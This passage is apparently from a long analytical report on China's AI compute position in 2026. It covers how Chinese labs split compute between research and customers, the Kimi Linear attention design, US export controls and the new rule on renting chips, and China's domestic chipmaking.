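Chinese developers have access to that much compute. At top speed, Horinger can perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations a second. Training often uses 16-bit arithmetic, which typically runs at half that speed, and a large run might achieve 40% of the 16-bit maximum. On those assumptions, the site could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days. Colossus 2, at the same efficiency, would need less than three days. In practice, Huawei has other customers at Horinger, and linking chips in separate buildings would slow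 the work, but one large Chinese site could still comfortably complete the run in a few months.

Kaplan's disclosure also affects the estimate of sixfold efficiency gains. Ho and colleagues needed figures for how much compute developers had used, and for closed models these are often outside estimates. If those estimates were too high by a growing margin, efficiency has been improving faster than Ho and colleagues calculated, and a tenfold compute gap amounts to fewer months of progress.

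Chips may still matter just as much to the contest as a whole, because the 10²⁶ figure covers a single training run and leaves out the experiments that showed Anthropic how to get so much from it. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A Chinese company that already knew the method could train the same model, but one that had to find the method itself would also need chips for its failed attempts.

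## Whether Chinese labs can pay for research as well as customers

Lin Junyang claimed that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, used most of their compute to serve customers. Figures published since the summit allow a partial check. At the start-ups Zhipu and MiniMax, most of the money still went to research in the first half of 2026, but the share spent on serving customers was rising quickly.

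Developers use compute for experiments, for the final training runs that produce released models, and for answering customers. They also use it when their own staff run finished models, for example to write code or generate training data. This internal use is hard to classify because it is technically inference but often serves research. At Zhipu, an agent running on GLM-5.3 helped engineers tune the software that serves a cheaper model, GLM-5.3-Flash. The company says this halved the development time for some of the software's basic routines. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending counts generating training data as research and has no separate figure for internal use.

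### How OpenAI, Zhipu and MiniMax divide their compute

OpenAI is the best-documented American case. Epoch AI used press reports of documents that the company showed investors in September 2024. The documents put that year's spending at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. That brought research and training to $5 billion, or 74% of the total. Assuming three years would raise the share only to 77%.

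By 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI reports elsewhere that OpenAI's spending on research compute still rose to a projected $9 billion. A company growing fast enough can spend more on research even while giving it a smaller share of its compute.

Little of the research money goes to final training runs. Epoch estimated the cost of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest run of the period, using ranges for the number of chips, the length of the run and the rental price. The low ends give a cost of about $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion. Even the higher figure is less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

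Zhipu and MiniMax disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared it with the estimated cost of training the models each company had released. They used the formula

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour,

where peak speed is in operations per second and utilisation is the fraction of that speed a chip achieves in practice. Take a run of 10²⁴ operations on Nvidia's H800, which has the H100's peak speed but slower connections between chips. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, the run needs 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million. Within the ranges that Denain and Wu considered plausible for pretraining, the cost could be anywhere from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

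Their central estimates were that final training runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Zhipu and 22.6% at MiniMax. If followers need fewer experiments, as Yao Shunyu's argument implies, final runs should take a larger share of their spending. Of the two Chinese labs, only MiniMax fits that prediction, and its figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for its video model, Hailuo.

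OpenAI, Zhipu and MiniMax all spent most of their research compute budgets on experiments rather than final training runs, but the amounts differed far more than the shares. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on experiments in 2024. Over roughly the following year, Zhipu spent about $190 million and MiniMax about $110 million. OpenAI's spending was therefore about 24 times Zhipu's and 41 times MiniMax's.

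The two start-ups' accounts also give a rough idea of how much computing goes to serving customers. Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports 2.13 billion yuan of research and development spending. Its cost of sales was 702 million yuan, and most of the increase came from computing fees, according to 李 (2026), in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%*. If computing made up 72% of research spending, as it had a year earlier, serving customers accounted for at most 31% of the total computing bill for research and customers. MiniMax spent $297 million on research and development, and its cost of sales was $96 million, according to 卜 (2026), in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源*.

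| Developer and period | Research and training | Customers | What the shares measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 26% | Compute spending |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | about 50% | Compute |
| Zhipu, first half of 2025 | 92% | 8% | Research computing fees and all costs of sales |
| Zhipu, first half of 2026 | 69% | 31% | The same, if computing took 72% of research spending |
| Zhipu, August 2026 | 27% | 73% | Projection from August revenue |
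| MiniMax, first half of 2026 | 76% | 24% | All research spending and all costs of sales |
| MiniMax, August 2026 | 47% | 53% | Projection from August revenue |

At the time of the summit, Lin's description did not fit Zhipu, because most of its customers bought models to run on their own machines and so used few of Zhipu's chips. In 2026 the company switched to selling access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model over the internet. API sales rose from 15% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 87% a year later.

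The August figures are much less certain because they depend on the assumption that each company's profit margin and research budget were the same as in the first half of the year. Zhipu's margin has probably risen, because it says the cost of producing a token fell by about 80% from the start of the year, while its average API price doubled. Serving customers would have accounted for less than half of Zhipu's compute spending in August if its margin had reached about 71%, or if its research spending had grown enough.

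Serving a popular model can quickly take as much compute as training it did. Zhipu trained GLM-5.3-Flash on about 30 trillion tokens. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as inference, so serving 90 trillion tokens takes about as much compute as pretraining did. Before the official release, Zhipu offered the model anonymously on two platforms for developers, where it processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days. At that rate, inference would match pretraining in about nine days. It would probably take longer in practice, because agents send the same text many times and a server can reuse much of the work.

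### Alibaba's position

Lin was speaking from experience at a cloud company with very diverse customers. To serve them, the Qwen team also supplied embeddings, which turn text into numbers for searching, and guardrails, which filter a model's inputs and outputs.

Epoch AI's estimates of who uses AI chips cover five American developers and no Chinese ones, so they can't show whether Lin was right about Alibaba. Google and Meta are perhaps the closest comparison. Epoch AI's first guess is that each company's main AI lab gets about half of its compute, and the rest goes to Google's cloud customers and to other products, such as recommendation systems. If Alibaba divided its chips in the same way, and Qwen used half of its share to serve customers, about a quarter of Alibaba's AI compute would be left for research and training.

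A large cloud company can pay for research out of its other profits, but its researchers compete for chips with other parts of the business. A start-up has less money and, until it becomes popular, fewer customers to serve. Lin's claim could therefore have been right about Alibaba in January but wrong about Zhipu.

Serving customers also takes fewer resources from research when the two use different chips. Zhipu runs GLM-5.3-Flash on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips, which leaves more of its imported chips for training. Customers' work can also help research directly, because Zhipu trains on records of long agent tasks that it collects through its network of developers.

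### Moonshot runs short

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026. Two days later it stopped selling new subscriptions because demand had nearly reached its capacity. It promised to add chips and reopen subscriptions in batches, and existing subscribers kept their access. Shen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that many users nevertheless found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models.

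Lian Jye Su, the Omdia analyst, said in an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026), that Moonshot did not have enough chips for the surge, but he thought the main reason was probably that it had underestimated K3's popularity. He also described the model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, as very demanding to run. Any company can underestimate demand, but one with easy access to chips can correct the mistake faster. Anthropic also needed more compute as demand grew, and was able to rent some from SpaceX, a competitor.

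*Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports that Moonshot said "all available computing resources" would go to existing subscribers. "Available" may have meant only the chips already set aside for customers, though taken literally the statement would mean that research stopped. If Moonshot had been willing to use all its research chips to serve customers, it might not have needed to turn anyone away. The pause in new subscriptions is therefore good evidence that Moonshot couldn't serve everyone who wanted to pay, but it doesn't show how much compute its researchers lost.

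Demand may have influenced what Moonshot worked on next. 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (2026) reports late-July leaks that the next version, K3.1, would mainly improve speed and agent tasks. A faster model can serve more people on the same chips, so work on speed helps with a shortage, but it also takes up researchers who might otherwise be looking for new methods.

Moonshot had good reason to put customers first. Its president, Zhang Yutong, said the release had multiplied annualised revenue from businesses and brought the largest one-day increase in the company's history. But each new customer also adds to computing costs, because a model company has to run its chips for every answer. A traditional software company can sell another subscription at almost no extra cost.

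### Who pays for the research

Customers still pay for only a small part of the labs' research. In the first half of 2026, Zhipu's revenue was 954 million yuan (about $142 million), five times as much as a year earlier. After the cost of sales, it had 252 million yuan left, which covered 12% of its research and development spending. MiniMax had $117 million in revenue and $21 million left after the cost of sales, which covered 7% of its research and development spending. Zhipu lost 2.07 billion yuan in those six months, and MiniMax lost $358 million.

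Growth has not yet closed the gap between Zhipu's income and its spending. Its gross profit rose by about 160 million yuan from the first half of 2025, but its research and development spending rose by about 540 million, according to 虎嗅网's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026). In 2025 as a whole, the company lost 4.72 billion yuan on revenue of 724 million, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026).

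Zhipu's managers said its annualised revenue had reached $1.6 billion in August, based on multiplying that month's revenue by twelve. That implies about 900 million yuan for the month, nearly as much as in the whole first half. At the first-half API margin of 25%, August's gross profit would have covered about 62% of an average month's research spending. MiniMax put its own annualised revenue at over $800 million. 晚点LatePost points out that "ARR", the abbreviation both companies use, can mean either recurring subscription revenue or a projection from all recent sales. One busy month can inflate the second figure.

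OpenAI also lost money, but more of what its customers paid was left for research. In 2024 it had about $3.7 billion of revenue and spent $1.8 billion on inference, which left about half of its revenue to put towards $5 billion of research and training compute. Zhipu had only about 25 yuan left from every 100 that its API customers paid in the first half of 2026. If it put all 25 into research and spent 72% of that on computing, every 100 yuan from customers would pay for 18 yuan of research compute.

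The difference in scale is larger than the difference in margins. OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Moonshot's annualised revenue was just over $300 million in June. Adding Zhipu's and MiniMax's annualised revenues in August brings the total to about $2.7 billion, and OpenAI's planned compute spending is 18 times that. If OpenAI uses half of its compute spending for research, as it did in 2025, it will spend about $12.5 billion on research compute every six months, 40 times Zhipu's entire research and development budget.

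Investors cover the shortfall. Zhipu raised about HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion) by selling new shares in July, enough to pay for more than six years of research at the rate it spent in the first half of the year. Investors valued Moonshot at about $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 and $35 billion after the release of K3. In early September, China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reported that Moonshot had filed confidentially for a listing, although Yang Zhilin had argued against hurrying to list eight months earlier. DeepSeek's valuation was even higher, at around $74 billion, although its revenue in the first seven months of the year was only about 475 million yuan.

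So Chinese start-ups can, for now, pay for both research and customers. They find it harder to buy chips with the money and to be sure that it will keep coming. Zhipu's shares rose from HK$116 at listing to a peak of HK$2,980 in June, then fell about 60% by the end of August. A company whose customers cover its research costs is less exposed to such swings.

### Testing Yao's second condition

Yao Shunyu said that China needed a stronger business market, and that building one purely at home would be very difficult. The start-ups' revenue has shifted towards businesses faster than his remarks might suggest. 第一财经's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026) reports MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, as saying that businesses provided about 80% of the company's annualised revenue in August, up from 30% a year earlier. At Zhipu, programming has become the main source of revenue, and the ten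 largest users' average daily requests grew to about 99 times their level at the start of the year.

Businesses have also accepted higher prices. Zhipu's average API price rose by about 101% from the start of the year, while the number of tokens it processed grew more than fortyfold. Better models probably explain much of this, and an industry-wide compute shortage may have helped Zhipu charge more. Its growth did not depend on undercutting everyone else. Moonshot was already charging about as much for K3 as Anthropic did for its mid-tier models.

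But some prices are falling. Zhipu sells GLM-5.3-Flash for a tenth of the price of GLM-5.2, although it says the cheaper model performs better. It aims its flagship at customers with long, difficult tasks and Flash at those who send huge numbers of simpler requests. This fits Yao's view that people pay a premium for the best model only when the work is valuable enough.

Foreign sales matter, as Yao expected. MiniMax earned 61% of its first-half revenue outside mainland China. But its mainland revenue grew more than fivefold in a year, from $8.6 million to $45.7 million, while its foreign revenue roughly tripled. Yao may have been too pessimistic about how fast the mainland market could grow.

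Moonshot has been trying to sell abroad without using its own chips. It was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about letting them host Kimi in return for a share of the revenue. The cloud companies would supply the compute, and Moonshot could spend its share on research. But Moonshot would depend on companies that sell competing models, and US officials were already scrutinising it over alleged technology infringements.

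Yao's second condition is therefore closer to being met than it was in January. The labs have paying customers, and more of them are now Chinese. But these customers don't yet bring in enough profit to fund research on the American scale, and serving them uses compute before the labs can spend that profit on new chips.

### Kimi Linear and the benefits of scarcity

Lin had suggested that a shortage of chips could force companies to find better designs. One candidate is Kimi Linear, which Yang Zhilin presented at the summit as Moonshot's next-generation architecture. It needs less computing power to process long inputs, which agents often produce as they read files and keep track of earlier steps.

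A Transformer with full attention computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each a list of numbers. It compares each token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, then uses the results to take a weighted average of their values. An input of n tokens needs n(n + 1)/2 comparisons, which is about 500,000 for a thousand tokens and 500 billion for a million. The model also has to keep all the keys and values in memory.

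Linear attention replaces this growing store with a table of fixed size, the matrix S. In the simplest version, the model adds each token's key k and value v to the table and reads from it with the query q:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

outputₜ = Sₜqₜ

The millionth token then takes no more work than the tenth. But the table only adds new values to old ones. Suppose a program sets x to 5 and later changes it to 7. If both values go in under the same key, the model reads back 12.

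Kimi Linear uses a form of linear attention called Delta Attention. The basic delta rule first looks up what the table currently returns for a key, then writes only the correction:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

Here β, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much of the correction the model makes. In the example, the table returns 5, the new value is 7 and the correction is 2. If β is 1 and the key has length 1, the model now reads back 7.

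Linear attention can save a great deal of memory. If each key and each value contains 128 numbers, the table holds 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers. Full attention stores 256 numbers per token, so it needs more memory than the table after 64 tokens and over 15,000 times as much after a million. But a small table can't preserve every detail of a long text, so designers often combine linear attention with other kinds. If three-quarters of a model's layers used linear attention and the rest used full attention, the memory needed for a very long input would fall by about 75%. A chip limited by memory could then handle about four times as many long conversations at once.

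According to ChinaTalk's summary, Yang claimed that Kimi Linear ran six to ten times as fast as full attention and was the first design of its kind to do better on long tasks. Zhipu has since adopted a similar idea in GLM-5.3-Flash. The model combines linear attention with sparse attention, which processes each token using only some of the earlier ones.

It is hard to know whether scarcity was the cause. Any company that pays for inference wants to make it cheaper, and American developers economise too. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI thinks the pressure to release it quickly was part of the reason.

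Zhipu's software for Chinese chips is a clearer product of scarcity. Those chips have too little memory, and move data in and out of it too slowly, for inputs of a million tokens. Zhipu's engineers made the chips do extra calculation to reduce the data they had to move, and send more data to each other to save memory. These and other changes made the whole service three times as fast as Zhipu's first attempt on the same hardware. The company says the chips now offer about the same value for money as mainstream imported ones for programming work. That helps Zhipu a great deal, but it mostly makes up for a handicap that American companies don't have.

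Greater efficiency also doesn't necessarily leave more chips for research. If the cost per token falls by 80% and customers use forty times as many tokens, the total cost is eight times as high. Zhipu's cost of sales rose about sevenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. At MiniMax, Yan plans to cut the cost of running the next model, M3.1, to about a third of what M3 cost at launch, lower the price and attract more use.

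## Buying American chips

A Chinese company that wanted more American chips in 2026 needed the consent of both the US and Chinese governments. Five days after the summit, Washington made sales of Nvidia's H200 to China possible, but few of the chips arrived before the summer, and in November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them. Two days later, the United States also restricted renting chips abroad, which had been a legal way around the controls.

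### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, sets the rules on which goods need a licence for export to which countries and how officials judge applications. Officials refuse applications that fall under a "presumption of denial" unless the applicant has an exceptional case. They weigh each application separately when the rules require case-by-case review.

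The controls cover chips made abroad with American technology, including Nvidia's, most of which are made in Taiwan. They depend on where the buyer has its headquarters as well as where the chips are going, so a firm based in Beijing needs a licence even for chips it wants to install in Malaysia.

The main test for an AI chip is its total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It performs 8-bit operations twice as fast, so its TPP is the same when calculated from those.

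The first controls, in October 2022, covered chips that had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 just met both tests. Nvidia then slowed the connections and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to these chips by dropping the test for connection speed and adding a limit on performance per unit of chip area. For a chip the size of Nvidia's, the limits now started at a score of 2,400. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, scored 2,368.

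Later rules were less consistent. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have set up a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration never enforced it. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 to China. That summer, the government agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue, but by then the Chinese government was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

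On January 10, 2026, the day of the summit, applications for licenses to export the H200 to China still faced a presumption of denial. Donald Trump had announced in December that he would allow the sales, but the rule allowing them did not take effect until January 15. The panelists therefore discussed China's compute shortage while the old restrictions were still in force, though they knew a change was coming.

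### What the H200 can do

The H200 went on sale in 2024. The scores in this table follow from Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | TPP score | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2.0 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 3.4 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | Needed a licence from April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4.8 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
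| B200 | about 36,000 | 8.0 | Presumption of denial |

The H200 does arithmetic almost seven times as fast as the H20, but its memory is only 20% faster. Training depends heavily on arithmetic, whereas a chip generating an answer often spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. The H200 is therefore a modest improvement on the H20 for serving customers but a large one for training models, where Lin Junyang thought China was losing ground.

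The H200 does arithmetic no faster than the H800, which Chinese companies could buy in 2023, but it has more memory and faster connections. American companies have moved on to the B200, which is more than twice as fast as the H200. Nvidia announced in November that Vera Rubin, the generation after the B200, had shipped.

### Approval in Washington, delay in Beijing

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 falls below both limits, while the B200 exceeds them.

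The exporter has to show that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from American customers. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the rules forbid military use. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of every shipment, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States on their way to China. This also gave the government a place to collect the 25% of sales that Trump had demanded.

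Another condition caps the total computing power of any one product sold to China at half of what American customers have received since its launch. If American customers had received a million H200s, Nvidia could send 500,000 to China even if no American was still ordering them. The cap was therefore not very strict for a chip that had been on the market for more than a year.

Beijing's position was less clear. Around the time of the summit, Bloomberg reported that China would soon approve some H200 imports for commercial use. Days later, Reuters reported that Chinese customs authorities had told agents the chips were not permitted. Both reports may have been right, since customs could turn chips away while ministries were still settling the terms. The conditional approvals for Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and ByteDance came afterwards.

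Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in May, but large shipments did not soon follow. On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then the US had licensed a broader group of buyers, as Levi Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, so US licensing was no longer the main obstacle.

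Deliveries picked up in August, when Beijing was issuing import licences case by case. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James (2026) wrote in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Washington was understood to have licensed up to 100,000 for each company, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. These were to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

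Ten thousand chips are useful but few by the standards of frontier AI. At 40% of their top 16-bit speed, they would need almost ten months to perform the 10²⁶ operations that Anthropic gave as an upper limit for most of its 2026 models. The full 100,000 could do it in a month.

On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips in the latest quarter and was no longer shipping them to China. Nvidia also left Chinese data centre sales out of its forecast for the next quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). In August it had likewise forecast no such revenue, despite the first deliveries (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). A forecast of zero therefore does not rule out later sales, but the announced halt makes them less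 likely.

Nvidia did not publish how many chips it sold for the $2.4 billion. At a roughly guessed price of $30,000 each, it would have sold 80,000, with about as much computing power as Huawei's whole site at Horinger had in August. The sales were very small compared with Nvidia's data centre revenue that quarter, which was $107.6 billion.

The halt came the week after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's longtime chief executive, resigned over revelations about an affair that raised national security concerns, according to an Associated Press report in ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affair, national security concerns* (2026). The new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Political pressure in Washington more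 likely explains the halt than weak demand does, because Chinese customers had just spent $2.4 billion in three months.

### Why Beijing might refuse chips that its companies want

The Chinese government and China's AI companies want different things from a chip. In *Chip War* (2022), the historian Chris Miller explains that China spends more on importing chips than oil, and that its leaders see this dependence as a weakness a rival could exploit. A company such as Tencent, by contrast, has to release a good model this year, so it gains little by buying a worse chip to help Huawei make a better one in 2029.

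If every Chinese company chooses the best chip available, domestic chipmakers lose revenue, and programmers have less reason to write software for those chipmakers' products. All the companies might benefit from a strong Chinese supplier in the long run, but each would prefer the others to pay for it, and an import limit makes them share the cost. The H200 was also less attractive to Beijing than its speed suggests, because it was good enough to draw orders away from Huawei but well behind the chips American labs were using.

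American policy had given Beijing another reason for caution. Within two years, Washington had allowed the H20, restricted it and allowed it again. A company that built its data centres around the H200 could expect similar reversals, and Nvidia's halt in November showed that the risk was real.

Shutting out the H200 completely would also have done harm, because Chinese labs needed good chips for training and domestic production was still small. Case-by-case import licences were a compromise that let Beijing admit some chips for the companies that needed them most and keep the rest of the market for Chinese suppliers. The government may also have hoped that holding back would persuade Washington to offer something better. But even a temporary refusal slowed the labs down, because chips that arrived later could not help with models being trained in the meantime.

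### Renting and smuggling

Chinese companies could often rent chips they could not buy. A data centre operator in Malaysia, for example, bought Nvidia servers, and the Chinese customer sent its data and programs over the internet. The chips never entered China or belonged to a Chinese company. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes this as the gap that the November rule addresses. Renting had a large advantage over buying the H200 because the operator could install Nvidia's newest models. The customer's access still depended on the foreign operator and, ultimately, on American policy.

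Smuggling puts the chips in China, where Washington cannot easily interrupt their use. A buyer might give a false destination, or an intermediary might order servers for one country and send them on to another. SemiAnalysis put the restricted Nvidia chips in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, which suggests that smuggling was much more important than licensed trade. If an H200 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 80,000 of them would need about 0.11 gigawatts, or about a thirteenth of SemiAnalysis's figure.

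Outsiders can find it hard to tell renting from smuggling, and both come up in discussions of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. Greenwood and Cameron give the official account in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (2026). The US Commerce and Justice departments said they had been investigating the company since 2024 over concerns that its chips had gone to restricted destinations. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, before the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation.

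Singapore opened its own inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations connected with server purchases, and says its investigation of Alice Huang is unrelated to espionage. Megaspeed says she left the company in August 2025. It has hired outside lawyers to lead an internal investigation, according to PBS News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026).

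The case attracted far more attention in November 2026 because of Alice Huang's connection to the scandal around Jensen Huang. The Information reported that the ties between the two had enabled more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China, which would be almost three times Nvidia's licensed sales in its latest quarter. This remains an allegation. The American departments have promised to pursue any criminal conduct that "may have occurred", but have not said that any did.

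### The remote access rule

A new American rule on renting advanced chips took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls it a "logical extension" of the existing controls, because a Chinese company already needed a licence to own such chips abroad. The rule uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" throughout, as a recent executive order requires. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

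An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Officials will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

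The threshold for "significant" is a combined TPP of 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. At 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, a cluster that size would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, though it could pretrain a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in just under eight months. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power for small experiments, but not for a frontier training run.

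They could try to rent just under the limit in many places, but the rule adds together data centres that are linked to share work. Unlinked sites would be of little use for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Such sites would be more useful for answering customers or testing many small ideas, and Lin thought China lacked the computing power for that kind of research.

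The rule also covers data centres that change customers. An operator that bought chips for a local bank and later rents them to a Chinese AI lab needs a licence once it passes the threshold. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. If they continue without it, they "face future export restrictions". This threat should work better on operators that plan to keep buying American chips than on those that already have all they want.

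"Commercial recommender systems", which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media, are exempt. The exemption matters to companies such as ByteDance, which needs many chips to recommend videos. It also makes enforcement harder, because the same chips can train a language model, and an operator may not know exactly how a customer is using them.

To curb smuggling, the rule also requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau considers diversion especially likely. American companies can still supply their own data centres in those countries without a licence if the exporter reports the shipments. The rule formally repeals the worldwide licensing system of January 2025 and tightens checks on factories that make advanced chips for designers in restricted countries.

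Parts of the new rule may change, since the public can comment until January 19. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be among the main issues for industry. The firm also thinks the bureau makes contestable claims about whether some earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. If those claims stand, operators may become more cautious than the rule alone requires.

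### Easier or harder than in January

Chinese companies have more American chips than they had at the time of the summit, but their prospects of getting more are worse. On January 10 they could not buy the H200, but they could rent better chips abroad with few legal limits and had a large supply of smuggled chips. By early December they had received perhaps 80,000 H200s, but Nvidia had stopped sending more, and renting chips on a large scale required a licence.

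The gain is small by American standards. In the one quarter when Nvidia's licensed sales to China were substantial, its worldwide data centre sales were about 45 times as large. The new restriction on renting could easily deprive Chinese labs of more computing power than the H200s provided, although nobody has published a reliable count of the chips they rent. Much also depends on how many licences American officials grant.

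The effects will take time to appear in new models. Existing rental contracts could continue into February, and the chips already in China will keep working. But Tencent has already warned of a possible delay to its next model. By Lin's argument, the changes since January are mostly bad for China, because its labs have lost some of the chips they could have used for research without taking any from customers at home. If Nvidia does not resume sales and the rental rule holds, growth in Chinese compute will depend mainly on smuggling and China's own factories.

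## Making advanced chips in China

Yao Shunyu told the summit that China's main technical bottlenecks were making advanced chips, above all the lithography, and the software for using them. Both have eased a little since January. DeepSeek and Zhipu now use Chinese chips to handle many requests, and a Shanghai company has begun building an older type of lithography machine. But Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will still produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

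### How an AI chip is made

Making an AI chip takes five main steps:

1. A company such as Huawei or Nvidia designs the chip.
2. A factory prints the design onto a silicon wafer. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film called resist, shines light onto it in the required pattern, etches away the uncovered material and adds new material. It repeats this for dozens of layers.
3. The factory cuts the wafer into pieces called dies and tests them.
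4. A memory maker builds high-bandwidth memory by stacking memory dies on top of one another.
5. A packaging company mounts the processor dies and the memory side by side on a base of very fine wiring, so that data can move quickly between them.

China has decades of experience in packaging chips. It has much more trouble printing them, getting a high share of working dies, and making memory. Developers also need software that lets them use the finished chips efficiently.

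### Fine patterns from older machines

The finest line a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

d = kλ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the process and is about 0.3 in good factories. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. They can print lines about 43 nanometres wide. A standard EUV machine, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33, can print lines about 12 nanometres wide.

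The Dutch company ASML makes all commercial EUV machines. It says in Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) that it has never sold one to a customer in China. Chinese factories therefore use multipatterning, in which they print every second line, etch those lines into the wafer, and then print the lines in between. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) explains that DUV machines can make 28-nanometre-class chips in a single exposure and 7-nanometre-class chips with multipatterning. These nanometre labels refer to generations of technology and no longer match the width of anything on the chip.

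A layer that needs four exposures occupies the machine for about four times as long as a layer that needs one. Each exposure is also another chance to misalign the pattern or damage the wafer. If every exposure ruins 1% of the dies and a chip has ten layers with very fine detail, about 90% of the dies survive with one exposure per layer, but only about 67% survive with four.

SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, accepts these costs. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. The process that Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030.

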